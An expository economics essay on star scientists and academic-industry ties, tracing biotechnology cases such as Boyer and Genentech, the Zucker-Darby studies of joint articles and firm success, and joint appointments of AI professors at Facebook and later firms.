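# Star scientists and joint academic appointments as links between firms and science

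## Star scientists and the ways a professor can work for a firm

For about fifteen years, Herbert Boyer was both a professor of biochemistry at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and a vice president and director of Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. In 1973 he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had reported the basic technique of recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, which lets a laboratory put a gene from one organism into another. In April 1976 Boyer and a venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to sell products made with the technique. According to LittleSis' *Herbert W. Boyer*, an entry in an online database of people in business and government, he kept both posts until 1991.

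Large drug companies had been commercialising biological discoveries long before that. The former UCSF chancellor J. Michael Bishop thought it was new for an academic to be so closely involved, and called it "a sea change" (quoted in UCSF, 2025).

A company that wants to use university science can read the journals, license patents or hire graduates. It can also form a tie with the scientist who does the research, ranging from a single joint paper to shared employment. Biotechnology firms did this on a large scale from the 1970s. Economists became interested because the firms with such ties tended to do better than the rest, for reasons that were not obvious. AI companies now recruit professors on similar terms, including some who work on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

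### The vocabulary

A star scientist is a researcher who produces far more important discoveries or papers than their peers. There is no standard threshold, so each study sets its own. Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (2001), in *Commercializing Knowledge*, used GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences, as it stood in early 1990. They counted as a star anyone who had reported more than 40 sequence discoveries or had written 20 or more articles reporting any. Prizes and fame did not count. They found 327 stars worldwide. Gene-sequencing machines were not yet widely used, so reporting many sequences still took considerable laboratory skill. Research-ethics restrictions kept Zucker and her colleagues from naming the stars, so the study does not show whether Boyer was one.

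Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has yet written down well enough for others to use without working beside someone who has it. This made new cell lines difficult to patent, because a patent is supposed to explain how to make the invention, and inventors found it hard to explain on paper how to make a new organism. Patent law came to let them deposit a sample in an approved depository, from which other people could eventually obtain the organism.

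Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced outside it. A company with no molecular biologists could subscribe to every journal in the field and learn very little from them.

Finally, a spillover is a benefit that a firm gets from other people's research without payment or contract, as when an engineer reads a professor's article and uses it to fix a production problem. Firms near great universities often do well. Spillovers may explain this, if useful ideas reach people nearby for free through seminars and conversation, but the firms may instead be paying the professors.

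### From a joint paper to founding a company

The loosest tie is a coauthored paper. In principle it requires no payment between the firm and the university or professor, since the university pays the professor, who teaches as before, and the firm pays its own scientists. Anyone can read the results, although either employer may claim a patent on an invention behind them. Zucker and colleagues classified every article by a star according to its relation to a given firm. An article is linked if the star wrote it with the firm's employees while belonging to another institution, affiliated if it lists the star as a member of the firm, and untied otherwise.

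Stars who wrote joint papers with a firm often had closer ties to it. Armstrong telephoned a random selection of the Californian stars who had linked articles in 1994, and found that most of them held significant equity in the firm or had helped to found it. Exclusivity agreements typically bound them to the firm as well. Interviews at universities and firms on both coasts also identified professors who led a company or ran a laboratory inside one. A linked article in biotechnology is therefore better read as a sign that some paid tie probably exists than as a separate type of tie.

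A professor who consults for a firm gives advice for a fee while continuing to teach and draw a university salary. The contract determines who owns the results. The firm usually wants the rights to them, which causes trouble if the same idea also came out of the professor's university laboratory. Genzyme, another early biotechnology company, had a long-term contract for advice with BioInformation Associates, a business owned by eight academics, one from Harvard and seven from MIT. One of the eight, Charles Cooney, also sat on Genzyme's board.

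A scientific advisory board is a standing panel of outside experts who review a firm's research plans. Biogen's included Phillip Sharp and Daniel Wang of MIT. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who won a Nobel prize in 1980, sat on several of the company's boards. Amgen's board had professors from UCLA, Caltech and Stanford. The firm pays board members, commonly in fees or shares, and they keep their university jobs and continue teaching. Members mostly give advice, so confidentiality comes up more often than ownership of results.

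A joint appointment goes further, because the university and the firm both employ the professor and divide the working hours between them. Each employer normally pays for its own share. The professor still teaches, often with a reduced load. Ownership of ideas can be awkward, since one employer may want to own an idea the professor had while working for the other, so the two institutions need some agreement about this in advance.

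A professor on academic leave keeps the university title but works wholly or mostly for the firm. The firm pays the professor and usually owns the work. Regular teaching stops, though some professors continue to supervise doctoral students. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* gave the example of Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington who took leave to work at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

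The closest tie a professor can have to a firm is to found it. A founder's main reward is shares. Some founders keep their chairs, as Boyer did, and others give them up. Edward Penhoet, who co-founded Chiron, had left the biochemistry faculty at Berkeley by the time he was running the company. Ownership is also most contentious when a professor founds a company, because the company may depend on an invention that belongs to the university. Scientists under contract to the University of California have to disclose their inventions to it. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (2019) recounts that researchers at UCSF isolated the DNA for human growth hormone in February 1978, reported it to the university's patent office and filed for a patent. Genentech hired scientists from the university, and growth hormone became one of the products behind the company's success. The university accused Genentech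 of infringement. The damages could have reached $2.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999), and in August of that year a judge ordered both sides into mediation.

UCSF's *Guidance on Start Up Companies and Equity Management* now requires a start-up that wants a licence to negotiate through a representative whom the university neither employs nor pays, and has not employed in the past year. A professor who founds a company therefore cannot personally negotiate with the university over their own invention.

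This ordering is only rough. Boyer was a founder and an officer, about as close as a financial tie gets, yet he remained a professor throughout. Domingos was on leave and working for a firm he had not founded. A joint paper may represent months of shared laboratory work, while a seat on an advisory board, though it sounds more formal, may involve only a few meetings a year.

### Facebook's dual affiliation

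The best-known joint appointments in AI are those at Facebook, now Meta. In 2018 the company expanded what it called dual affiliation at Facebook AI Research (FAIR). It said at the time that many FAIR researchers already split their time with a university. Yann LeCun, who had launched FAIR, and Rob Fergus did so with New York University (NYU), Joelle Pineau with McGill, and Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra with Georgia Tech. There were others in Montreal, London and Tel Aviv. The 2018 recruits included Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington, for a laboratory in Seattle, and Abhinav Gupta and Jessica Hodgins of Carnegie Mellon, for one in Pittsburgh. Axios put the number of dual hires at a dozen or more.

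The professors continued to teach, advise graduate students and publish. Facebook promised millions of dollars to the schools from which it had hired, so that the professors could spend less time raising funds for their laboratories. It also planned to support doctoral students who would work with both FAIR and their university supervisors. In France, it increased its number of doctoral fellows under a national industrial PhD scheme from 15 to 40. The company compared these arrangements to those in medicine, law and business, where professors have long combined teaching with practice.

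The company offered assurances about intellectual property more than rules. LeCun told reporters, according to GeekWire, that Facebook was "not too possessive about IP" and never used its patents to stop others from using its technology. He also said that it took only one or two people from each university, to avoid disrupting their departments. Critics, including the Berkeley professor Ben Recht, argued that the arrangement harmed students and research.

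Professors described as "splitting time" between Facebook and a university did not always divide it evenly. According to Axios, LeCun spent 80% of his time at the company, which left about one day a week for NYU. The Computer History Museum's *Yann LeCun*, a profile from those years, describes the professorship as his part-time job. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, who joined in 2018, spent most of his time at Facebook and continued to advise students. Facebook's announcement gives no figure for Pineau, so there is no reason to assume she split her time evenly.

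LeCun and Pineau have both left Meta for other companies and kept their university posts. LeCun left in late 2025, as Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports, and is now executive chairman, but not chief executive, of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris-based start-up that raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round. He is still a professor at NYU, where he teaches and supervises graduate researchers, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. Pineau, who had risen to lead FAIR, moved in 2025 to the Canadian company Cohere as chief AI officer, and TIME's *Joëlle Pineau* (2026) still describes her as a McGill professor.

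### Two jobs and two affiliations

Researchers who want to count the ties between thousands of scientists and firms rarely have access to employment contracts. They rely instead on the affiliations listed on papers, which are easy to read too much into.

A researcher has a joint appointment when a university and a firm both employ them over the same period. In publication data, a dual-affiliated researcher is an author who lists both a university and a company on the same paper. Dual-affiliated researchers often hold joint appointments, but a doctoral student who spends a summer at a company may also list both institutions, and so may someone who did the work at a university and had moved to a firm by the time the paper came out.

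The opposite error occurs when a professor has a company post but leaves it off the paper. Zucker and colleagues note in a footnote that Boyer had a policy of never publishing a genetic-sequence discovery as a Genentech employee or with one. A search of the sequence literature for joint work between Boyer and Genentech would therefore find nothing, although he had founded the company and was one of its officers. The method still identified Genentech, which had more stars than any other firm in their data, but it would have missed Boyer's tie to the company.

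An even looser category is the multiply affiliated author, who lists different institutions on different papers. Such an author may have held two jobs at once or simply changed jobs. LeCun did both, according to the dates in Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*. He joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988, became a professor at NYU in 2003 after a short spell at another company's laboratory, and worked for Facebook from 2013 to 2025 while remaining at NYU. A database that pooled his papers without their dates would connect him to AT&T and NYU in the same way as to Facebook and NYU, even though he only held the Facebook and NYU jobs at the same time. Including dates only partly solves the problem, because papers can appear a year or more after the work, so the old and new employers overlap in print for a while after any move.

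Academic leave is even harder to detect from the affiliations listed on papers. A professor on leave might list the company, the university or both, and a count of papers would record the same arrangement as a departure from academia, no company tie or a joint appointment, respectively.

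## Theories of why firms need the scientist and not only the paper

Darby and Zucker (2002) argue in *Growing by Leaps and Inches* that a breakthrough, while it is new, is nothing like a file on a floppy disk. They object that economists have traditionally treated technology as information, which is expensive to discover and almost free to copy. Anyone could read the 1973 article in which Cohen and Boyer reported gene splicing, and if reading it had been enough, a company would have had little reason to offer a professor shares or a laboratory.

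### How a discovery stays with its discoverers

Zucker and colleagues argue that new knowledge starts out tacit, and that it tends to be more tacit the further a discovery lies from what people already know. A small advance can build on the words, equations and machines of earlier work, so a competent specialist can learn it from an article or a lecture. A breakthrough has less earlier work to build on, and even the discoverers may not be sure which of their steps at the bench are crucial. Complex tasks are harder still to describe, because no set of instructions covers every contingency. For example, a surgeon who finds internal bleeding during an operation has to decide whether and how to depart from the textbook.

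Discoverers could in principle codify their know-how as instructions, formulas or equipment that strangers can use, but this takes time, and at first only they can do it. Before anyone knows what the discovery is worth, too few people want the instructions to justify the effort. If it proves to be worth little, scientists have better things to do. If it proves valuable, the few people who understand it have to choose between explaining it and using it to discover more, and they will often prefer the research. Zucker and colleagues conclude that scientists never codify the average discovery and codify valuable ones only after a lag, which tends to grow with the discovery's value.

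The lag may not grow with value, because a valuable technique also attracts people who would profit from making it easy, such as textbook writers and companies that sell laboratory kits. The discoverers' time limits the technique's spread only while nobody else can explain the method, and their first students can soon do so. The rest of the argument still holds as long as the lag is long enough for a firm to benefit from it.

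During the lag, few people can use the discovery, which protects it even without a patent or secrecy. This natural excludability requires the knowledge to be both scarce and tacit. Such knowledge is much more like an ordinary good than like information on a floppy disk, because a scientist who spends the day at one firm's bench cannot spend it at a competitor's. Even if the university owns a patent on the invention, the professor can hold out for most of the value if nobody else can make it work. Darby and Zucker cite a survey in which university licensing managers said that 71% of the inventions they had licensed needed the inventor's cooperation in further development to succeed commercially. The figure reflects the managers' opinions and does not separate inventors who supplied tacit knowledge from any who simply finished an unfinished invention.

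It also takes skill to see what a new technique could be used to make. Swanson, Genentech's first chief executive, liked to explain how the company got such good royalty terms from the drug company Eli Lilly for human insulin made by modified bacteria. He said Lilly's scientists were so sure Boyer was attempting the impossible that nobody bargained seriously until Genentech told them it would announce its success at a press conference in three days. Swanson was a founder describing a deal he had won, so he may have exaggerated.

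### Learning in the discoverer's team

Outsiders acquire tacit knowledge through what Darby and Zucker call "learning-by-doing-with". According to Zucker and colleagues, discoverers are mostly willing to teach only during their own laboratory work, so their teammates are the ones who learn. A firm that employs some of those teammates also acquires the knowledge, and it should acquire more the longer the star works with them at the bench.

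The main evidence for this step comes from GenBank. Zucker and colleagues report that 81% of new authors entered the database by writing with someone already in it. Excluding single-author papers, newcomers wrote only with other newcomers 36% less than established authors wrote only with each other.

The 81% figure supports the theory, but not strongly. We would expect a high figure if people had to learn the methods from someone who could already use them, but most laboratory science works this way. Doctoral students usually publish first with their supervisors, even in fields where every technique is in the textbook, and a newcomer may need an established scientist's equipment and grants more than their know-how. The figure would be more informative if compared with the same figure for a mature field.

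Zucker and Darby, in *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, report that star bioscientists were particularly protective of their ideas in the early years and tended to collaborate within their own institutions, which slowed the spread of their techniques. They conclude that a firm needed to work closely with these scientists in the laboratory to commercialise the breakthroughs.

In this theory, it makes no difference whether the firm's staff work beside the star in a company laboratory or a university one. Zucker and Darby (1998), in *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, report that American collaborations often took place in company laboratories, to secure the property rights. In Japan, where professors at national universities could not start firms on the side, companies sent their employees to work in the university laboratories.

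Firms must spend heavily on development and marketing before a discovery earns anything, and they lose this money if the product fails. If competitors could learn the technique straight away, they might push the price down before the first firm had recovered its costs. Zucker and colleagues therefore think firms choose discoveries where they can keep enough of the knowledge to themselves to cover those costs. Where science advances in small, well-documented steps, the same reasoning favours hiring competent scientists at a low wage. We should therefore expect firms to compete for stars mainly in fields that have recently had a breakthrough.

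### Why the advantage should end

Every person who learns the technique can teach it to others, so natural excludability gradually declines. Darby and Zucker illustrate this by supposing that six people in two laboratories could do genetic engineering in 1973, and that each practitioner could teach at most one other person per year. The number of practitioners would then at most double each year, reaching no more than 6 × 2ᵗ after t years, or 6,144 by 1983. Each of these practitioners would still command a large premium.

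The result is very sensitive to the speed of teaching. If it took two years to train someone, the ceiling in 1983 would be only 192. Five more years at the original pace would raise the ceiling to nearly 200,000, and scarcity would hardly matter. These numbers are hypothetical. In Darby and Zucker's more elaborate model, training lasts several years, but the number of practitioners still grows at most exponentially from a small base.

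While the skill is scarce, newcomers will work for less to acquire it, so the discoverers get cheap assistants as well as high returns. Eventually any reputable graduate programme teaches the technique, and knowing it earns only a normal return on the cost of learning it. In *Star scientists and institutional transformation*, Zucker and Darby (1996) estimated that the knowledge of the most productive bioscientists had extraordinary scientific and financial value for about 10 to 15 years after the 1973 discovery.

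In *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, Zucker and Darby attribute the value of star scientists to the combination of scarce knowledge of the new techniques and the genius to apply them well. Only the scarcity runs out, and a firm may be able to renew its advantage by moving on to the next hard problem. In *Defacto and Deeded Intellectual Property*, Zucker and Darby conclude that the most successful high-technology firms stay near the edge of science, where tacit knowledge keeps imitators out. This seems plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If ties to stars stopped benefiting firms once a technique was routine, that would fit the theory, and if the benefits continued, one could credit either the star's talent or a newer technique.

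### A famous name as a signal

The signalling hypothesis is that investors or partners take the star's name as evidence of a quality they cannot observe. An investor in 1980 who could not tell a sound cloning project from a hopeless one could still recognise a Nobel prize. The star's firm then raises money more easily and can spend it on research, so it might well end up with more products than its rivals, even if the star never taught its staff anything.

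A star scientist's name is informative to investors only if weak firms find it harder to obtain. This is plausible for a professor who has a reputation to protect and several firms to choose from, but less so for one who joins many advisory boards for the fees. Signalling therefore works only with some selection, because investors rely on the star having picked a good firm.

Zucker and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion by Stephan and Everhart that firms used scientists as signals when going public. They reply that almost every scientist in a top management position had held it since the company was founded, so the firms had not brought them in for the share offering. I doubt this settles the matter, because a new company has to persuade venture capitalists long before it sells shares to the public, and a famous founder helps with that too. The reply also covers only managers, whereas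 a firm that wants a scientist's name can get it more cheaply by offering a seat on its advisory board. Better evidence for their view is that, of the ten top biotechnology companies they examined, seven had linked articles but only four reported a star on their team when they went public. At least three companies with linked articles therefore did not advertise a star where a signal would have been most useful.

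### Stars who choose good firms

Selection could also explain why firms with star scientists do better. Stars understand the science better than most investors do, so they may join the firms with the best prospects, which would have succeeded without them. A professor may also found a company because they have just made a valuable discovery. The company's success may then come from the discovery, and a competent team with a licence might have done as well.

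Firms also choose which scientists they work with. *Labor Mobility from Academe to Commerce* (Zucker, Darby and Torero, 2002) found that stars moved to firms faster when they were of higher quality, when there were more firms nearby, and when the local stars already working in firms were productive. Because the matches were not random, a simple comparison of firms with and without stars would mix the star's contribution with the effects of whatever brought the two together, though this does not show that the stars contributed nothing. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) model this sorting in the labour market, where scientists' ability and preferences interact with the different uses that universities and companies have for basic and applied research.

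### Freedom as part of a scientist's pay

A firm may also let its scientists publish with professors because scientists like publishing. It is hard to measure how much they value this, because the ablest scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, which can hide any pay they give up for that freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compares job offers made to the same person, using biologists who received several offers after their postdoctoral training, so differences in ability between people do not affect the result. Offers with more room for science paid less, including among jobs outside universities. The result disappears when offers are not compared within each person.

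Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, put the difference in Stern's data at roughly 20–30% of salary, but this average hides wide variation among scientists. *The Price of Silence*, based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing for no extra pay. Others wanted a large premium, which rose with ability and quality of training. A firm that banned publication would therefore have to pay an especially large premium to hire the ablest recruits.

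This is a problem for using joint papers to measure knowledge transfer, because some of them may be closer to a staff benefit. A firm that allows joint papers could attract better scientists for the same pay and do well for that reason, regardless of what its staff learned from the professor. However, both studies concern people early in their careers, so the figures may not apply to professors who already have a chair and the freedom that comes with it.

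### Control over the choice of project

Aghion and colleagues base a theory of universities on the same preference. In their model, a product needs k successive stages of research and is worth V if all of them succeed. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that doesn't advance the product. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability α, but learns which strategy they prefer only after seeing the problem.

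A university lets scientists choose, so it can pay them R, what they could earn in another profession. A firm makes them follow the practical strategy. It cannot credibly promise otherwise, since it could always buy laboratory equipment that only suits the work it wants. Following the less attractive strategy costs the scientist z, so the firm has to pay R + (1 − α)z. With one scientist and one stage left, the expected payoffs are:

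- in a firm, pV − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university, αpV − R

The firm does better when pV is greater than z. At earlier stages, the value of reaching the next stage takes the place of V. This value is smaller the further the project is from a product, so the condition is harder to meet. Universities should therefore do the early research and firms the late research, and a project should never move back to a university. Near the end, with a $10 billion drug in sight, a firm will pay extra to keep everyone on the task. At the first of ten stages, if the other nine have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success is worth only about $10 million, and salaries matter much more.

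Moving research to a firm too early can lower its chance of success. In one of their numerical examples, with eight stages, the best policy keeps the first three in a university and gives the product a 7.8% chance of success. If a firm takes over after the first stage, it hires few scientists for the early work and the chance falls to 4.4%. The example sets academic wages at zero, which exaggerates how many people a university could employ, so it illustrates the mechanism more than the likely size of the effect.

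The model does not require tacit knowledge, since an entrepreneur can buy an idea outright and hire other scientists to continue the work. It explains why a firm looking for early-stage science has to go to a university, but not why the firm needs the discoverer. Aghion and colleagues point out that some scientists might refuse to move to a firm at any wage, which suggests a reason for joint appointments. A part-time post could be the only way to get any of their time, since the scientists would keep control of their research for the rest of the week.

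### Telling the explanations apart

Transfer, signalling and selection could all operate in the same firm, and all three predict that firms with stars do better, but their other predictions differ. Evidence on nearby stars with no tie to a firm is of limited use for telling them apart. If such stars do nothing for the firm, that counts against free spillovers, but it is also consistent with signalling, because a firm cannot advertise a professor it has no connection with, and with selection, which gives no reason to expect a benefit.

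A star's departure could be more informative, although other scientists may keep using the star's published work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, studied 9,483 elite academic life scientists and found that when one moved away, scientists at the old location cited the mover's earlier articles almost as often as before. The reason for leaving also matters, since a star may leave because they expect the firm to decline, and the decline would then look like a result of the departure.

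| | Knowledge transfer | Signalling | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | More joint work brings more success, especially with new techniques | Papers help if investors notice them; a few may be enough | Papers accompany success but add little once we allow for the firm's prior quality |
| Advisory-board names | Little benefit without work at the bench | Famous names bring money and partners | Good firms have better names, which do not cause their success |
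| Nearby stars with no tie | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| Timing | Gains follow the joint work and fade as the technique becomes routine | Gains follow the announcement and fade once the firm has its own record | Signs of quality appear before the star arrives |
| A star's departure | Research suffers, but less if the staff have already learned the technique | Investors lose confidence; research suffers mainly through lack of money | An unexpected departure changes little; a voluntary one may follow bad prospects |

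## Biotechnology firms with and without ties to star scientists

Lynne Zucker and Marilynn Brewer began collecting data on elite bioscientists and biotechnology firms at UCLA in 1988, and Michael Darby joined them in 1992. Their database records who wrote each article and which firms existed at the time. This let them compare firms that published with stars to firms that did not, and check whether having stars working nearby helped a firm.

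### How the database identifies stars and ties

The researchers chose their 327 stars by counting the gene sequences each scientist had reported in GenBank by early 1990. These stars were about 0.75% of GenBank's contributors but made almost 17% of its contributions. GenBank took in articles from every country and in every language, so the threshold did not favour Americans. 1990 was a sensible place to stop because, by the end of the 1980s, sequencing had become so routine that a major university would no longer accept a new gene sequence as the basis of a doctoral dissertation.

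The definition of a star scientist favours genetic engineering because it relies on reported gene sequences. The other basic technique of the period was cell fusion, which joins an immune cell to a tumour cell to make a fast-growing source of antibodies. A leading expert in cell fusion might never have reported a gene sequence. Zucker and Darby acknowledge this bias but reply that genetic engineering dominated the commercial applications.

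Star status also depends on hindsight. A scientist who published their twentieth sequence article in 1989 already counts as a star in 1978, when no firm could have known how productive they would be.

The researchers collected the stars' sequence articles by hand and recorded where each author worked at the time. *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (Zucker, Darby and Brewer, 1994) used an early version of the list with 337 stars. They had written 4,315 articles and had 7,718 coauthors who were not stars.

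Whether an article is linked, affiliated or untied depends on the firm. Suppose a star at UCSF writes an article with two Genentech employees. The article is linked for Genentech but untied for every other biotechnology firm in the San Francisco area, and it adds to the nearby science that those other firms might use for free. If the star had listed Genentech as their own institution, the article would be affiliated with Genentech. "Nearby" means in the same metropolitan area, including its outer suburbs, as defined by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

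Each firm therefore has separate totals for linked, affiliated and nearby untied articles. The linked total is meant to measure how much work a star did with the firm's scientists. A star's seat on the firm's advisory board does not add to this total unless a joint article follows.

### Where the firms began

In the first study, Zucker and colleagues examined where and when biotechnology firms started. They divided the United States into 183 economic areas and counted the firms that entered biotechnology in each area each year from 1976 to 1989. They included new companies and new biotechnology units inside existing ones. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1998.

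They analysed the yearly counts of new firms with a Poisson regression, a standard model for count data in which each extra unit of an explanatory variable multiplies the expected count by a fixed factor. The main explanatory variable was the number of active stars in the area, meaning stars who had published at least three sequence articles in the past three years. Only 134 of the 213 stars who first published in the United States were ever active there.

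The number of active stars was one of the best predictors of where and when firms began. Great universities had a separate effect, so stars were not just a proxy for a good biology department. The number of stars started to grow rapidly some years before the number of firms did. Areas with more venture capital firms had fewer foundings once the model included stars and universities, which is surprising if would-be founders lacked money.

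This study could not show why firms started near stars. Some stars may have founded the firms, and others may have sold their time to them. Entrepreneurs may also have settled near good laboratories to hear about discoveries early. All three explanations would produce a similar geographic pattern, but only the last is a spillover.

### California firms with and without joint articles

Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (1998) addressed this ambiguity in *Geographically Localized Knowledge*, a study of California biotechnology firms. They looked at each firm's products in development, products on the market and employment growth.

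Firms in the same region as universities whose stars published a lot had more products in development, which at first suggested spillovers. The researchers then separated the articles that stars had written with the firm's own scientists from other articles by local stars. Zucker and Darby report that the apparent benefit of location came entirely from the firms with joint articles, and that the other articles had no positive effect.

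Five joint articles went with roughly 860 extra employees, five extra products in development and 3.5 extra products on sale. The average firm in the later national study had 1.9 products in development in 1990, and 0.28 linked articles. A firm with five joint articles was very unusual, and the estimated difference in products in development was more than twice the average firm's total.

Zucker and Darby report that collaborating with stars had about as strong an effect on firms' success in Japan as in the United States. They measured success in Japan by patents because they had no employment data. Japanese companies sent staff to the professors' laboratories, so the benefits were much less local than in the United States. This helps separate the effect of collaboration from that of proximity, because in California the firms that worked with a star were usually also close to one. In Japan,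 the benefit seems to have gone to the firms that did the joint work, even if they were based elsewhere.

### The ten leading firms

The third study, *Commercializing Knowledge* (*Management Science*, 2002), extended the comparison to 342 firms across the United States. About three-quarters were new entrants, and the rest were existing companies that had moved into biotechnology.

Zucker and colleagues begin with the ten most valuable biotechnology companies of 1994. Seven of them had linked articles: Genentech, Centocor, Chiron, Biogen, Amgen, Immunex and Genetics Institute. The share among all 342 firms in the study was far lower, at most 23%. The study's averages imply that these firms together had only about 96 linked articles by 1990, and one firm had 20 of them, so at most 77 firms can have had any.

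Of the three exceptions, Genzyme had no linked articles, but it had published with other professors at leading universities and had a contract with the eight academics from Harvard and MIT. IDEXX Laboratories had also published with such professors. ALZA had no ties of either kind. It was founded in 1968, before genetic engineering, and specialised in delivering drugs more than in discovering them. A firm could evidently become very valuable without a star if it did not depend on the new science.

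In an earlier summary, Zucker and Darby reported that nine of the ten most successful new biotechnology firms had linked articles by 1985. The focus on new firms, and possibly a different ranking, could explain why this figure is higher.

The amount of joint work also varied widely among the leading companies. Centocor had one-twentieth as many articles with leading university scientists as Genentech, although the two would count as equally connected in a yes-or-no comparison.

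### What one more joint article implies

The main analysis by Zucker and colleagues accounts for age, funding and technology, which a simple comparison of leading firms with the rest does not. For patents, they had data for every year from 1976 to 1991, or 3,152 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The outcome was the firm's cumulative number of biotechnology patents. The model controlled for whether the firm was a new entrant, how many years it had been in biotechnology, whether it used recombinant DNA and how much venture capital it had raised.

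In the version that includes only the star measures, the coefficient on linked articles is 0.0872. If L is the number of linked articles, the model is:

expected patents = exp(0.0872 × L + everything else)

One linked article multiplies the expected number of patents by exp(0.0872), or about 1.09. Five multiply it by exp(5 × 0.0872), or about 1.55.

To turn this into a number of patents, take a new entrant in its tenth year in biotechnology that uses recombinant DNA, has raised $4.3 million in venture capital (about the average in 1990, in 1984 dollars) and has no other star articles, whether affiliated or nearby. The study's coefficients give the following predictions:

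| Linked articles | Multiplier | Expected patents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 4.4 |

The first joint article is associated with about a quarter of an additional patent, and five with one and a half. Other characteristics mattered more. Firms using recombinant DNA had 3.4 times as many expected patents, and each additional year in biotechnology multiplied expected patents by 1.33, about as much as three joint articles.

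The corresponding coefficient for products in development is 0.0959, so five linked articles go with about 62% more products. For a firm that would otherwise have the average of 1.9, that is only 1.2 extra products, compared with five in the California study. The two estimates need not conflict, because in the national model linked articles multiply the number of products a firm would otherwise have. A firm that could expect eight products without a star would gain about five. But the California figures are not a good guide to what a typical firm gains from five articles.

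The precision of the estimate is also hard to believe. The coefficient of 0.0872 is 54 times its standard error, even after the researchers corrected for some of the known problems with Poisson models. The outcome is cumulative, so a firm with ten patents in 1985 still has those ten in 1986, and the 3,152 observations overlap heavily. In the employment analysis, which used a different model with one observation for each of 233 firms, the coefficient on linked articles was only 2.2 times its standard error.

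### Does the coauthor have to be a star?

Finding the stars took years of hand coding, so Zucker and colleagues also tried a measure that was easier to compile. They used a commercial database to count the articles that each firm's employees wrote with any scientist at the 112 American universities that received the most federal research money. They counted only articles in four fields central to biotechnology and recorded how often other scientists cited those articles.

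This measure also predicted success. It fitted the patent data slightly better than the star measures did, but it fitted the data on products on the market less well. A company that wanted a rough guide to its rivals' scientific ties could therefore have used this cheaper measure.

The researchers also tested whether an article written with a star is worth more than one written with another professor from a leading university, by putting both measures in the same model. Nearly every linked star article also counts as an article with a leading university, so here the coefficient on linked articles measures only what the star adds.

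For patents, that coefficient is 0.0237, compared with 0.0872 before. The coefficient for an article with any leading university scientist is 0.0099, so the total for an article with a star is 0.0336 if the articles' average citations stay the same. Five articles without a star are therefore associated with 5% more patents, and five with a star are associated with 18% more. The simpler model gives a much larger increase of 55% for five star articles.

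In the same model of firms' patents, the coefficient on affiliated articles, those by stars who belonged to the firm, is negative (−0.0092). Zucker and colleagues attribute this to "the special circumstances of one or two firms" with most of these articles, and their data support this explanation. By 1990, the 342 firms had about 170 affiliated articles, of which a single firm had 139, so the coefficient mostly reflects that firm. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether employing a star helps or harms a firm.

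The results for the other outcomes are less stable. The table below gives the coefficients on linked articles before and after adding the measures for leading universities, and the coefficients on nearby untied articles. "ns" marks estimates that the researchers did not report as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Linked articles, star measures only | Linked articles, university measures added | Nearby untied articles, star measures only |
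|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, 1976–1991 | 0.0872 | 0.0237 | 0.0001 (ns) |
| Patents weighted by citations, 1976–1991 | 0.0904 | 0.0510 | −0.0001 |
| Patents, one observation per firm, 1991 | 0.0966 | −0.0401 | −0.0005 |
| Products in development, 1990 | 0.0959 | −0.0177 (ns) | 0.0003 (ns) |
| Human therapies and vaccines in development, 1990 | 0.1006 | −0.0352 | 0.0013 |
| Products on the market, 1990 | 0.0630 | 0.0858 | −0.0010 |
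| Human therapies and vaccines on the market, 1990 | 0.1072 | 0.0329 (ns) | 0.0003 (ns) |
| Employees in 1994 (logarithm) | 0.1201 | −0.0148 (ns) | 0.0015 |

Every coefficient in the first column is positive, and most are similar in size, but half of those in the second column are negative. The researchers attribute this to multicollinearity, meaning that the two measures are too closely correlated for the model to separate their effects. Firms that wrote many articles with stars also wrote many with other leading professors. If almost every firm with one kind of coauthor also had the other, there would be few firms from which to tell which kind mattered, and small differences between a few firms could push one coefficient up and the other down.

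The results in the third row of the table are especially hard to reconcile. Stars had a positive effect on patents beyond that of other professors when the researchers used all the years of patent data, but a negative effect when they used a single observation per firm. Zucker and colleagues prefer the yearly data because it uses the timing of articles and patents and has many more observations. This is reasonable, but the extra observations come from the same 342 firms.

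The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that successful firms published with leading university scientists than that those scientists had to be stars. The evidence that they had to be stars comes mainly from the yearly patent data.

### Nearby stars and the argument for markets

If knowledge spread freely through seminars and conversation, a firm should have benefited from the stars in its area whether or not it worked with them. The coefficients in the last column of the table show no consistent benefit. Some are positive, some are negative and some are indistinguishable from zero.

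The effects of nearby untied articles also look smaller than they are. Comparing the effects of one article of each type is misleading because a firm had an average of 165 nearby untied articles and only 0.28 linked ones. Comparing typical differences between firms makes more sense. A difference of one standard deviation in nearby untied articles (about 150) corresponds to 21% more therapies and vaccines in development and 25% more employees, but 14% fewer products on the market. A difference of one standard deviation in linked articles (1.7) corresponds to 19% more therapies and vaccines in development.

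For that outcome, nearby untied stars had about as strong an association with success as joint work did. The national data do not rule out a spillover, but the association may have another cause, since every firm in an area has nearly the same total for untied stars and areas differ in many other ways. The apparent benefit of nearby science also changes with the outcome, whereas that of joint articles appears for every outcome when the model includes only the star measures.

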